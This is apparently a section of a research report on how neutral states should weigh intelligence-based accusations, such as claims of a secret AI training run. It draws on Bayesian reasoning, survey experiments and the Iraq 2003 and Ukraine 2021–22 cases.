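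The neutral state therefore needs to know how many indicators the analysts examined. An accuser could help by announcing in advance which indicators it will publish, whatever they show. Scott proposes that politicians name a topic and let the agencies choose the contents. This might help for the same reason, provided listeners trusted the agencies to include evidence that did not fit the accusation.

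Unlike Milgrom's salesman, a government can falsify its data. Suppose an accuser would obtain a genuine internal training log in 40% of cases where a training run took place, and would forge a convincing one in 5% of cases where none did. The log then has a likelihood ratio of 8, however incriminating its contents. A training log is mostly text and numbers, so a neutral state might reasonably fear that it is easy to forge. This fear also makes honest governments more secretive, because a real log would persuade fewer people but expose its source just as badly. Accused governments rarely confirm the evidence against them, but one did in 1917. Some Americans suspected that the British had forged the German telegram to Mexico until the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, admitted that he had sent it.

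### Track records and backlash

A listener who cannot inspect the evidence may fall back on the accuser's track record. Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, offer a simple model of how this might work, which they use to explain surveys in which American accusations made some people doubt Russian war crimes more. Suppose a listener has counted α past claims by a source that proved right (hits) and β that proved wrong (misses), and starts with a prior π that the accused is guilty. After the accusation, the listener's belief in guilt is

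πα / (πα + (1 − π)β).

This is the same as multiplying the prior odds by α/β, so the ratio of hits to misses serves as the likelihood ratio. If the prior is 0.3 and the source has six hits and four misses, the new belief is 1.8/(1.8 + 2.8), or 0.39. With three hits and seven misses, it is 0.9/(0.9 + 4.9), or 0.16. The second case is an example of backlash, because the accusation lowers the listener's belief in guilt.

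The backlash depends on assuming that the source is equally accurate about the guilty and the innocent. A source that is right 30% of the time would then accuse 30% of the guilty and 70% of the innocent. A listener would usually be right to believe the opposite of what such a source said, but few governments are wrong that consistently.

A more familiar kind of bad accuser accuses every state, guilty or not. Its accusations have a likelihood ratio of 1, so a listener who puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 should stay there. If three in ten of the states it accuses are guilty, its record is also three hits and seven misses, and the formula again lowers the listener's belief from 0.3 to 0.16, wrongly treating the accusation as evidence of innocence.

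A source's accusations can be useful evidence even when well under half of them are true. In the worked example at the end of the previous section, only 90 of the 630 accusations were true, yet each one justified raising the estimate of guilt from 10% to 14%. Accusing states at random would have been right only 10% of the time. A listener should therefore compare the source's hit rate, the share of its accusations that are true, with the share of guilty states among those it might have accused. Chaudoin and Lim asked respondents, among other things, how likely the United States was to be telling the truth when it criticised another country. Someone who answers 40% is estimating a hit rate, and could still, without contradiction, treat an American accusation as mild evidence of guilt.

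An accusation can sometimes be evidence of innocence. An agency with a good source inside a laboratory may keep quiet so that it can go on listening, while politicians with no source to protect lose nothing by talking. If a government accuses publicly in 30% of cases with a run and 40% of cases without one, the likelihood ratio is 0.75, and a prior of 0.3 should fall to about 0.24. A thin release can also lower belief when the listener expected more, as when an official who had assumed that Washington had photographs sees only one anonymous quotation.

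Otherwise, backlash is hard to explain as either sound reasoning or wishful thinking. Chaudoin and Lim point out that most models of motivated reasoning, in which people favour conclusions they like, predict that listeners will disregard unwelcome information. These models do not generally predict that listeners will shift their beliefs in the opposite direction.

The model also leaves out what an audience infers when a government releases nothing. Chaudoin and Lim defend this by observing that news readers seldom think about the articles a newspaper chose not to write. That seems right, but a foreign ministry employs people to notice when Washington stops mentioning a data centre.

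### How an accusation changes trust in the accuser

An accusation may change a listener's opinion of the accuser as well as the accused, even if nobody ever investigates it. In Chaudoin and Lim's model, the listener adds the new claim to the accuser's record as a fraction of a correct claim, equal to the probability she now gives to guilt. If the accuser has made six correct claims and four wrong ones, and the listener initially thought guilt 30% likely, the accusation raises her estimate to 39%. The record becomes 6.39 correct claims out of 11, and the accuracy she expects from the accuser falls from 60% to 58%.

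Under the formula, an accusation raises trust only if the listener already thought guilt more likely than not, so a surprising accusation lowers it. If the prior is 10%, as it might be for a secret training run, an accusation lowers the same source's expected accuracy to 56%, whether or not the run took place. A conclusive investigation would then raise that figure to 64% if it confirmed the claim or lower it to 55% if it refuted it. An accuser that is confident of its facts therefore has an interest in a quick investigation. A long record also limits the loss, because a source with 60 hits and 40 misses would fall only from 60% to 59.5%.

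In practice, nobody has a complete tally of past lies. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) models an online seller of refurbished phones whose public score counts every honest admission of a fault but only the lies that buyers detect. Suppose that for every 100 faulty phones, the seller admits the fault in 50 and lies about the other 50, and buyers detect 10 of the lies. The score then settles at about 83% (50 honest reports out of 60 counted), although the seller is honest only half the time. If buyers know how many lies escape detection and correct for this, the seller no longer gains by managing the score, and its best policy is either always to be honest or always to lie.

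An intelligence service's public record omits some of its true claims and some of its false ones. Accused governments seldom confirm an accusation, so many correct claims are never publicly confirmed, while people remember spectacular errors such as the American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Suppose a service makes 20 claims and 12 are true. If outsiders eventually confirm a quarter of the true claims and expose half of the false ones, its public record will show three hits and four misses, even though it is usually right. Other rates of confirmation and exposure could make the service look more accurate than it is.

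An intelligence service's record on one subject may also be weak evidence of its ability on another. A service that has counted tanks correctly for decades has shown that it can count tanks, and perhaps that it reports its counts honestly, but not that it can tell from outside whether a cluster of chips is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

### Saving credibility for one lie

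A government can also build a track record deliberately. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers a listener who is unsure of a speaker's motives and can judge them only by the speaker's actions. The speaker becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. A hostile speaker therefore has a reason to behave like a friend for a while, then use its reputation to pass off a lie when enough is at stake.

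Suppose a neutral state thinks there is an 80% chance that an accuser is honest and a 20% chance that it is an opportunist that has told the truth about small matters and will now allege a training run whether or not one happened. An honest accuser would report 90% of real runs and would mistakenly report a run in 5% of cases without one. If the neutral state could rule out the opportunist, the likelihood ratio would be 18, and an accusation would raise its estimate of the probability of a run from 10% to 67%. With a 20% chance of an opportunist, the neutral state should expect an accusation in 92% of cases with a run and 24% of cases without one. The likelihood ratio drops to 3.8, and an accusation raises the estimate only to 30%.

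More true claims about small matters would not help in this example, because the opportunist would have made them too. An honest accuser can distinguish itself only by telling the truth when a lie would have gained it a lot, for example by withdrawing a mistaken accusation.

Anne Sartori takes a more hopeful view of the same incentives. *The Might of the Pen* (2003) treats diplomacy as cheap talk between states that meet repeatedly in different disputes. A state caught bluffing is less able to communicate in the near future, and so less likely to get what it wants. Governments therefore have a reason to be honest even when a bluff might work.

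Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, find that this reason is not always strong enough. In their model, a patient player faces a series of short-term opponents, announcing each time what it intends to do and then acting. The player can secure a high payoff from a reputation for honesty if its opponents are unsure which actions are open to it, but otherwise it may do badly. It builds this reputation by making promises that others can compare with its later actions. A government could build a similar record in AI policy by, for example, promising to publish an inspection report and then publishing it. Claims about a secret training run give it fewer opportunities to do so.

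Some scholars doubt that reputations matter much between states. Mercer examined several crises before the First World War in *Reputation and international politics* and concluded that a national reputation is not worth fighting for. He was writing about reputations for standing firm, and a reputation for accurate intelligence might work differently. But scholars who do find effects of reputation find them mostly in disputes linked in some way to the earlier one, which again suggests that a record of accurate intelligence on tanks would carry over poorly to claims about AI.

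A first, isolated accusation about AI training looks more like Sobel's case than Sartori's. The accuser might gain years of advantage over its main competitor, and outsiders might never establish the truth. If its leaders thought the lead in AI would settle most later disputes, they would also care less about being believed in them. They would still have some reason to protect their credibility, because the United States would continue to need other governments to believe it about missiles and terrorism. Career intelligence officers have more reason than most to protect that credibility, since they usually outlast the politicians they serve. A neutral state might therefore give more weight to a claim that the agencies had endorsed in their own name than to one that came only from a president's office.

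An agreement with regular reports and inspections would bring the situation closer to the one Sartori describes. The accuser would make many claims, inspectors would settle them within months, and a false claim would weaken the accuser's case in the next dispute. Neutral states can also reduce the temptation to lie by responding to a first accusation in small steps. If an unverified claim leads only to a request for access to one building, the accuser gains little by risking its reputation on a lie.

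## Survey experiments: whose accusations people believe

If listeners discount a claim because of who makes it, the same claim should persuade more people when it comes from someone they trust. Chaudoin and Lim tested this in October 2024 with 6,742 people in Turkey, India, Indonesia and South Africa. They gave randomly chosen groups an identical accusation and changed only the name of the accuser. They picked these countries because none is firmly aligned with the West or its adversaries, and none had joined the sanctions against Russia over its invasion of Ukraine.

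### One accusation, two accusers

Everyone in the experiment read a sentence about Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The control group read nothing else. A second group also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes during the invasion. A third group read the same accusation, but attributed to the International Criminal Court, which prosecutes individuals for such crimes. Respondents then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that Russian leaders had committed war crimes in Ukraine.

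In all four countries, people trusted the Court more than they trusted the United States. Turkish respondents rated their trust in the Court at an average of 54.6 out of 100 and in the United States at 36.3. The gap was about 15 points in Indonesia and 10 in South Africa. It was smallest in India, where the Court scored 72.8 and the United States 67.7. Of the four countries, only South Africa belongs to the Court, so people can trust an international body that their own government has declined to join.

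The American accusation backfired, as people who read that the United States had accused Russia rated Russian guilt 2.1 points lower on average than the control group, whose average was 68.7. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the sentence had no effect. The Court's accusation had no detectable effect on the average rating (−0.3 points). Ratings were about 1.8 points higher after the Court's accusation than after the American one, mainly because the American one lowered them.

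Chaudoin and Lim then split respondents by whether they trusted the accuser more or less than the median person in their country, and by whether they had thought Russian violations of the laws of war more or less likely. The table shows each group's change in belief, in points. The p value is the probability of a change at least that large if the accusation had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

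| Respondent's earlier views | Accusation by the Court | Accusation by the United States |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in accuser, Russian guilt less likely | +2.79 (p = 0.078) | −0.33 (p = 0.83) |
| More trust in accuser, Russian guilt more likely | −0.72 (p = 0.59) | −0.73 (p = 0.59) |
| Less trust in accuser, Russian guilt less likely | −0.82 (p = 0.53) | −3.21 (p = 0.015) |
| Less trust in accuser, Russian guilt more likely | −3.04 (p = 0.057) | −4.42 (p < 0.01) |

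The track-record model from the previous section predicts the most persuasion in the top row and the most backlash in the bottom row. The Court's results fit this pattern. Neither of its two larger effects is significant at the 5% level alone, but the difference between them is (p < 0.01). The American accusation persuaded no group, not even the people who trusted the United States and had room to change their minds.

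All these effects are small. The Court's best result raised a group's average from about 62 to about 65, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1.14. The average response to the American accusation corresponds to a ratio of about 0.9. If a listener responded similarly to an accusation of a secret training run, a prior of 10% would rise to about 11% with the first ratio or fall to about 9% with the second. These conversions are rough because they treat a group's average as if it were one person's belief. Still, a better messenger appears to change belief much less than the imperfect inspection in the earlier worked example, which raised an estimate from 14% to 73%.

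A real release might have a larger effect. By October 2024 the war had lasted more than two and a half years, and the Court had issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023, so many respondents had probably heard such accusations before. News of a secret data centre would be less familiar. The experiment also gave respondents no evidence, whereas a declassified release usually includes some.

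Support for action did not closely follow beliefs about guilt. Chaudoin and Lim write that American accusations lowered support for measures such as sanctions, but the average changes in support for sanctions and aid were below a tenth of a point on a five-point scale and not statistically significant. Support for sanctions fell more clearly, by 0.19 points (p = 0.019), among people who distrusted the United States and already thought Russia guilty. The Court's accusation raised support for military aid to Ukraine by 0.22 points (p = 0.011) in the group it came closest to persuading.

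### Effects on trust in the accuser

Respondents who read the American accusation trusted the United States about 1.5 points less than the control group did. The same accusation from the Court raised trust in the Court by about 1.8 points.

As the model predicts, both accusers gained more trust, or lost less, among people who already believed the accusation. But the Court gained trust at least slightly in all four groups, while the United States lost trust in three of them. The accusation hurt American credibility most among people who had trusted the United States but thought Russian guilt less likely, with a loss of 3.0 points (p = 0.038).

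Chaudoin and Lim suggest, but did not test, that people may assume a court has weighed the evidence before it speaks, but not assume the same of a government. If they are right, a state releasing intelligence could gain some credibility by putting its evidence through a procedure that outsiders can observe, even if some of the evidence stays secret.

An accuser's own conduct may matter too. Respondents who thought it more likely that the United States had broken the laws of war trusted it less, by about 2 points for every 10 points of suspicion. This is only a correlation, and dislike of the United States could explain both answers. In two experiments, though, Americans became less willing to criticise or penalise another country when it replied by pointing to American misdeeds. China could reply the same way if the American government accused it of an undeclared training run while keeping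 its own runs secret.

### Interested parties and independent experts

A country that says it is the victim of a broken agreement has an obvious stake in being believed. Chaudoin and Lim cite 2024 research by Harlan Cohen and Ryan Powers, which found that accusations by the wronged country had weak effects because people thought them less credible. This would be a problem for an AI agreement between the United States and China, because the United States would have the most reason to watch for a Chinese violation, and probably the best intelligence about one, but would also be the wronged country.

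Cyberattacks resemble secret training runs more than war crimes do, because ordinary people cannot see who was responsible and have to rely on technical experts. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave 2022) studied how Americans judge claims about who carried out an attack. Both Democrats and Republicans responded much more favourably to independent experts' evaluations than to those of the intelligence agencies. They were judging their own country's agencies, so distrust of a foreign power cannot explain the difference.

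But independent experts need evidence to examine. The victim of a cyberattack can give them access to the damaged computers. With a secret training run, the accused state would hold most of the equivalent evidence, and the experts might have little to examine except what the accuser chose to show them.

In another experiment by Leal and Musgrave, when the question linked blame for an attack to retaliation, Democrats appeared to answer strategically to avoid endorsing a proposal by President Trump. Some people who seem to reject an accusation may therefore be objecting to what the accuser wants to do about it. A neutral government might likewise question American evidence about a training run because it does not want to join American export controls.

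Intelligence agencies can sometimes persuade the public. Before the 2020 American election, they exposed Russian covert operations intended to influence the result, and survey evidence suggests that the exposure reduced the operations' effect on voters. The results were similar when the analysis excluded Democrats, who had the most reason to welcome information that discredited leaks about Joe Biden. But in this case a government was warning its own citizens about messages aimed at them, and they could act on the warning by being more careful about what they believed. A neutral state that acted on an accusation against China would risk a quarrel with a large trading partner.

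### Denials, excuses and rebuttals

Accused governments usually respond, and *Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt 2025) tested several responses on about 2,800 Americans. Respondents imagined news reports, five years in the future, that an unnamed country might have invaded its neighbour or was imprisoning members of opposition groups. The accused government declined to comment, denied the report, or admitted and defended its actions.

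Denials worked moderately well. They lowered respondents' certainty that the government was responsible by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale and made them less willing to punish it. Excuses reduced that willingness more, lowering the score on the researchers' combined measure of support for punishment by 0.28, compared with 0.16 for denials. In the invasion scenario's excuse, the government admitted the attack but argued that emergency action was justified against countries that harbour terrorists.

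Morse and Pratt compared denial with a refusal to comment, which can look like an admission. Respondents may have been reacting sensibly to that difference, so the effect of denials may be consistent with the earlier argument that a listener should learn almost nothing from a denial. Denials had about twice the effect in the invasion scenario, where the government blamed separatists, as in the human rights scenario, where it offered no alternative story, but that gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

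Some respondents then read a rebuttal from a United Nations expert body. In the invasion scenario, the body said that physical evidence and eyewitness testimony confirmed the government's responsibility. These rebuttals cancelled the effect of the denials, even when respondents also read that critics had accused the United Nations of bias. Because the rebuttals both came from an international body and mentioned evidence, researchers cannot tell from the experiment which of the two persuaded people.

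Rebuttals only partly reversed the effect of the excuses. This would matter if inspectors confirmed an undeclared training run and the accused state replied that a national emergency had justified it. Other governments could still disagree about whether to punish the state, even though the facts were settled.

Most of this research measures public opinion, and officials may react differently. Morse and Pratt therefore repeated their experiment with officials from nine countries, including India, South Africa and the United States. They sent about 22,000 messages on LinkedIn and got 285 usable responses, 56% of them from Americans. The officials reacted much as the public did. Excuses clearly made them less willing to punish, denials probably did too (p = 0.07), and the United Nations rebuttal again cancelled the effect of a denial. Denials seemed to work better on officials from poorer countries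 and excuses on those from richer ones, but the sample was too small to confirm either difference.

So denials seem able to sway officials despite their expertise. But these officials were answering a questionnaire alone, whereas a government judging an American accusation can ask its own intelligence service, demand a private briefing and take weeks to decide. Voters who distrust the United States can also constrain a government, even if its officials find the accusation convincing.

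### Evidence from commercial satellites

Few experiments vary the evidence behind a government's claim. One exception is *Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos 2021), which used survey experiments to test the effect of satellite images sold by private companies. Anyone can compare such images with official statements. After his 2018 summit with Kim Jong Un, for example, President Trump announced that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat. Within months, researchers used commercial images to identify 13 hidden missile bases there. The experiments showed that commercial images could shift public opinion, and that they strengthened or weakened the effect of similar information from the government, depending on what they showed.

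This suggests that a government may be more persuasive when it confirms a private group's discovery than when it speaks first. In 2021 the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, used commercial images to identify more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in western China. According to Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program*, US Strategic Command, which oversees America's nuclear arsenal, then all but confirmed the finding on Twitter. It had probably known about the silos for some time, and waiting allowed it to discuss them without revealing how it knew.

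Commercial images are not entirely independent of governments, however. During the war with Iran in 2026, the American satellite company Planet told customers that the US government had asked imagery providers to withhold pictures of the conflict zone indefinitely. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Planet agreed and released images only case by case. In Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026), industry sources said that officials had quietly urged firms to limit public access, though the government had not issued direct orders.

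If the accusing government persuades a satellite company to withhold some photographs, the selection problem described in the previous section extends to commercial evidence. The published photographs can still be genuine, but outsiders see only part of what the satellites recorded. A neutral state could reduce the problem by buying images from companies in several countries, preferably including one outside the accuser's influence.

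### Silence and sacrifice in the laboratory

The theory of unraveling predicts that senders will reveal almost everything, because receivers treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a game where senders could reveal or withhold private information. Contrary to the theory, senders revealed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of withheld information, at least without repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and those who expected more trust withheld more.

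Listeners who are too trusting see less evidence. In the earlier example of the secret file, a neutral state that saw no file should have put the probability of a training run at 35%. If it trustingly put the probability at 45%, governments would show only files stronger than 80%, instead of 70%.

People can also overlook a speaker's motives. In another experiment, senders told more falsehoods when they had a financial incentive to seem truthful, but receivers rated them as no less truthful than senders without the incentive. This seems to contradict the distrust of the United States in Chaudoin and Lim's surveys. Perhaps people discount speakers mainly by reputation and seldom work out what a stranger would gain by lying or hiding something. If so, they might trust an unfamiliar accuser too much and believe the United States less than its evidence warrants.

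Feedback might correct such errors, but people get little feedback on intelligence claims. Some foreign ministries have an advantage over the public because they can compare foreign claims with reports from their own agencies.

In another experiment, reported in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2018), senders made a claim with two parts, only one of which could be verified. Receivers were more likely to see the sender's best evidence when the sender chose which part to verify, but receivers did not earn significantly more or less than when they chose it themselves. If this carries over to AI inspections, letting an accuser pick the first building to visit may do little harm, provided the inspectors remember why the accuser picked it.

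Laboratory results on costly signals are less encouraging for a government that hopes to persuade others by making a sacrifice. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) randomly made some players more resolved than others. The resolved players were more likely to accept a cost to show their resolve, as the theory predicts, but their opponents did not back down as the resolved players expected. In Quek's later experiments, described above, a small cost added credibility only if the sender could recover it. A government cannot recover a minor source that it exposes to support an accusation, so the sacrifice may add no credibility.

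An audience's feelings about the sender can affect how it responds even to costly signals. Chaudoin and Lim describe work by Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun (2020), in which people with warmer feelings towards Iran responded more to costly signals from Iran. They might have believed what they wanted to, or sincerely thought such signals more reliable. In either case, a costly signal would do least to persuade people who dislike the government sending it, who are the people that government most needs to convince.

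### From war crimes to AI training

None of these experiments asked people about AI training. Most respondents would know much less about it than about the war in Ukraine, and might have no firm belief for an accusation to change. They might then rely even more on their opinion of the accuser, or they might pay closer attention to evidence because they had not yet taken sides. Researchers could test this by describing the same alleged training run to every respondent while varying the accuser and the evidence offered (for example, none, a satellite photograph or an inspector's report).

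General opinion polls offer a partial substitute. Chaudoin and Lim cite the 2025 Democracy Perception Index, based on surveys in more than 100 countries, in which China's net favourability was 19 points higher than that of the United States and Russia's was only 4 points lower. Such polls measure how much people like a country, not whether they would believe it about AI, but the two are probably related. In the four-country survey, respondents' warmth towards the United States was closely correlated with how often they thought it told the truth when criticising others (above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

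Even if people like China, they may not believe its accusations. In a 2023 study by Daniel Mattingly and James Sundquist, which Chaudoin and Lim cite, Chinese diplomats' positive messages about China persuaded Indian respondents, but their attacks on the United States backfired. If that pattern holds for AI, China would gain more support in India by opening its data centres to visitors than by accusing American companies of secret training.

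## The record of past releases: Iraq 2003, Ukraine 2021–22 and the 2026 election files

Survey respondents react to a sentence or two, but governments judge real releases using their own intelligence, diplomatic reports and past experience. Outsiders can now check three large American releases. The claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 were false, the warnings about Ukraine in 2021–22 were true, and the files on China that President Trump released in July 2026 did not support what he said about them.

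Researchers cannot use these cases to estimate how often governments believe declassified claims, because they are famous. If White House officials still find something to publish about once a week and approve two-thirds of the requests, as in early 2024, they release about 35 items a year, most of which attract little attention. To estimate that rate, researchers would need a full list of releases and a record of how each government reacted before the truth came out. These cases are more useful for explaining why particular governments believed or doubted the claims.

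### Powell at the Security Council

On 5 February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build nuclear ones. According to UN News' *Stories from the UN Archive* (2024), he held up a small vial and said that "solid sources" backed every statement. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, sat behind him. The United States invaded Iraq the following month.

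Powell played the Council recordings of Iraqi officers and showed it satellite photographs of suspected weapons sites and drawings of trucks that he said were mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He withheld the names of informants and said that he could not share everything the United States knew. He also understated the doubts within the US government. He mentioned that some experts thought Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets and not for enriching uranium, but not that these experts included the US Energy Department's specialists.

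After the invasion, American-led search teams found no weapons stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The claim about mobile laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had spoken to German intelligence and later admitted making it up. Powell had cited him and three other sources, one of whom American military intelligence had already labelled a fabricator.

Four sources are much stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. Suppose each is three times as likely to report laboratories if they exist as if they do not. Four independent reports then have a combined likelihood ratio of 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), which raises a prior probability of 10% to 90%. If all four repeat one man's story, the ratio is only 3 and the probability rises to 25%. The Council could not question the sources, so it could not tell how independent they were.

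The recordings were genuine but ambiguous. In one, an officer told a subordinate to clear out scrap areas before inspectors arrived. He might have been hiding weapons or making sure that nothing forbidden was left.

Powell's presentation mainly won over governments that already leaned towards the United States. Ten countries in central and eastern Europe, all hoping to join NATO, endorsed the evidence the same day, while France, Germany, Russia and China rightly treated it as a reason for more inspections. The Bush administration also used its intelligence to lobby the Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, and the French president, Jacques Chirac. It persuaded neither, according to Dylan and Maguire's *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (2022).

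### How Chinese and Russian officials use Iraq

Chinese and Russian officials have since cited Powell's presentation when rejecting American claims about other subjects. In March 2021, Western governments imposed sanctions on Chinese officials over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Hua Chunying, a spokeswoman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, responded that the United States had attacked Iraq over weapons of mass destruction and later admitted that its evidence was "nothing more than a small tube of white washing powder" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Regular Press Conference on March 26, 2021*, 2021).

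Powell used the vial to show how small an amount of anthrax could do harm, and never presented it as a sample from Iraq. His real errors were worse than the one Hua described, but they take longer to explain.

Hua then said that the United States, Britain and France had launched air strikes on Syria in 2018 because of a staged video of a chemical attack. International inspectors later concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine. By listing the two cases together, Hua used a false American claim to discredit one that the inspectors would later support.

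Hua also cited Iraq to challenge evidence that had not come from American intelligence. An Agence France-Presse journalist asked whether all the news organisations that had reported independently on Xinjiang were following American instructions. She replied that she had no idea how certain Western media were connected with the United States, but that they had played a disgraceful role.

Her main witness was Lawrence Wilkerson, Powell's former chief of staff. She played a 2018 video in which he said that the CIA "would want to destabilize China" and that stirring up unrest among the Uyghurs would be the best way. Wilkerson was describing what the CIA would want, not an operation he had seen. He had also long criticised American foreign policy, so his remarks are weaker evidence than they may seem coming from a former American official who appears to speak against his own country's interest.

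At a UN Security Council debate on 31 January 2022 about Russian troops near Ukraine, Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, demanded to know where the figure of 100,000 troops came from (UN Security Council, *Threats to international peace and security*, 2022). He said he remembered "these tricks" from when Colin Powell "waved around a vial with an unknown substance" in 2003. Russia invaded Ukraine 24 days after the debate. A government can cite Iraq whether or not it is guilty, so the reminder is not evidence about the new accusation.

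### What the United States and Britain released about Ukraine

In 2014 senior American intelligence officials stopped the Obama administration from telling NATO what it knew about Russian forces in Crimea and eastern Ukraine. According to the BBC's *Ukraine*, President Biden decided to act on the new intelligence and in early November 2021 sent the CIA director, William Burns, to Moscow to warn that Washington knew what Russia was planning. Two weeks later Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO. Jones (2026), a monograph on American intelligence sharing over Ukraine, describes how the administration balanced its aims against the risk to sources and methods.

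Until January 2022, as Dylan and Maguire recount, officials issued general public warnings that relied mainly on open sources and less sensitive satellite images. They then began to publish details of Russian plans to stage attacks as a pretext for war and to install a friendly government in Kyiv. These details probably came from more sensitive intelligence. Apart from the satellite images and some confidential briefings for trusted journalists, most releases gave the agencies' conclusions without the underlying intelligence. The public could therefore check the claims about troops but not those about Russia's plans.

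At the UN Security Council's January 2022 debate, the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said that Russia had used more than 2,000 rail cars to move troops and weapons towards the Ukrainian border. She also said the United States had evidence that Russia planned to have over 30,000 troops near the border between Belarus and Ukraine by early February. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, asked what basis there was for insisting that there might be a war, since Russia had denied planning one.

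India, Brazil, Mexico, Kenya, Ghana and Gabon also spoke. None of the six disputed that Russian troops were near the border, and none said it expected an invasion. Several had reasons to avoid taking sides. India's ambassador mentioned more than 20,000 Indians living in Ukraine, and Kenya's recalled how African countries had suffered from Cold War rivalries. Gabon's complained that alarm on one side and denial on the other were dividing the Council.

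Mexico's ambassador, Juan Ramón de la Fuente, said it was encouraging that Nebenzia had ruled out a Russian invasion, and described this as "a unilateral statement of non-aggression". A denial is weak evidence about whether an accusation is true, but De la Fuente had turned this one into a public promise that Russia would visibly break if it attacked. An accused state's denial of a secret training run could serve the same purpose if it included a promise that inspectors could later check.

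### Why Paris, Berlin and Kyiv doubted the warnings

Only Britain and the Baltic states took the warnings of a full-scale war seriously, according to LRT's *‘Only Brits and Balts were onboard’* (2022). The article summarizes a Washington Post investigation based on interviews with more than three dozen officials.

French intelligence officers assumed that Russia was bluffing. Dylan and Maguire write that the officers also suspected American and British motives, with some reason, because the disclosure campaign did aim to change French policy. The Americans and British could not share their sources, which made the claims harder to accept. Almost until the eve of the invasion, French officials continued to suggest that Russia would not invade. General Éric Vidaud, who led French military intelligence, later lost his job over the failure.

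The new German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, wanted better relations with Moscow and at first treated the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline from Russia as a private business project. By mid-February he was warning of serious consequences, but he would not publicly threaten to cancel the pipeline until Russia recognised Ukraine's breakaway regions. His reluctance may have had as much to do with what Germany stood to lose by acting on the warnings as with doubts about their truth.

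The Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, asked Western governments not to spread panic, which was hurting Ukraine's economy. Nebenzia, Russia's UN ambassador, quoted him to the Security Council, using the words of the president whose country Russia was accused of planning to invade to dispute the accusation. Zelensky may have expected war and stayed calm in public to prevent a run on the banks, but his administration seems to have doubted until the invasion began that Russia would attack on such a scale.

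Iraq is the usual explanation for these doubts, but it does not fully explain how countries responded. *Public intelligence as a strategic tool* (Marleku, 2025) attributes French and German scepticism to distrust left by past intelligence failures. But French intelligence officers were already sceptical of American claims before the invasion of Iraq, before anyone had shown those claims to be false. Ukraine's leaders also doubted the warnings of a Russian invasion, although Ukraine had sent troops to Iraq and depended on American military aid. British officials believed the warnings, even though Britain had made many of the same false claims about Iraq as the United States. They had helped to collect the intelligence and could judge its sources themselves.

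The other explanation is that many governments already considered an invasion unlikely, because they thought it would harm Russia so much that Putin would not order one. Marleku cites research that Sweden's intelligence services misjudged Russia's intentions because of deeply held assumptions. The Baltic states, which were under Soviet rule until 1991, found an invasion easier to imagine.

Those who thought an invasion unlikely were hard to persuade because the best public evidence, photographs of troops, did not distinguish an invasion from a bluff, since a convincing bluff also needs real troops. Dylan and Maguire point to better evidence, such as field hospitals, bridging units and spare ammunition, which a bluffing army has less reason to move. The intelligence on Putin's plans bore most directly on his intentions, but France could not assess its sources.

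A low prior and hidden sources can reinforce each other. Suppose a French analyst puts the chance of an invasion at 10%, an Estonian analyst puts it at 50%, and both read the same report on Putin's plans. They would give the report a likelihood ratio of 18 if they knew how good the source was, but they don't know, so they give it a ratio of 3.

| | Before the report | After it, source hidden | After it, source known |
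|---|---|---|---|
| French analyst | 10% | 25% | 67% |
| Estonian analyst | 50% | 75% | 95% |

The French analyst would have come to expect an invasion if either the prior had been higher or the source had been known.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, believes that more evidence would not have helped. He would be right about anyone whose prior was low enough. An analyst who started at 1% would reach only 15%, even with a known source. But Sullivan helped decide what to withhold, so he has an interest in believing that releasing more would not have helped.

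The existing belief that Russia would not invade probably mattered more than Iraq, because governments with little reason to resent the Iraq war made the same mistake. The damage from Iraq may have been that allies became less willing to trust undisclosed sources. A state that wants to convince others of a secret training run should therefore find out whether they doubt the act or the source. A government that thinks no laboratory would dare to break the agreement needs evidence of motive and opportunity, while one that distrusts the accuser's informant needs some way to check what the informant said.

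Sullivan also tried to make agreement about the likelihood of an invasion less necessary by telling allies that the United States would take diplomacy seriously if they took military planning seriously. Suppose preparing for a war costs a tenth of what it saves if the war comes. A government should prepare whenever it thinks the chance of war is above 10%, so the French analyst who put it at 25% should support preparations while still expecting no invasion.

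### Showing the intelligence to China

Over three months, American officials also held half a dozen urgent meetings with senior Chinese officials, showed them intelligence on the Russian build-up, and asked them to tell Russia not to invade. The Japan Times reports, citing American officials, that the Chinese foreign minister and the ambassador in Washington were among those who rebuffed them, saying they did not think Russia was planning to invade. After an exchange in December, the Americans obtained intelligence that Chinese officials had passed the information to Russia, described the warning as an American attempt to divide the two countries, and said they would not stand in Russia's way.

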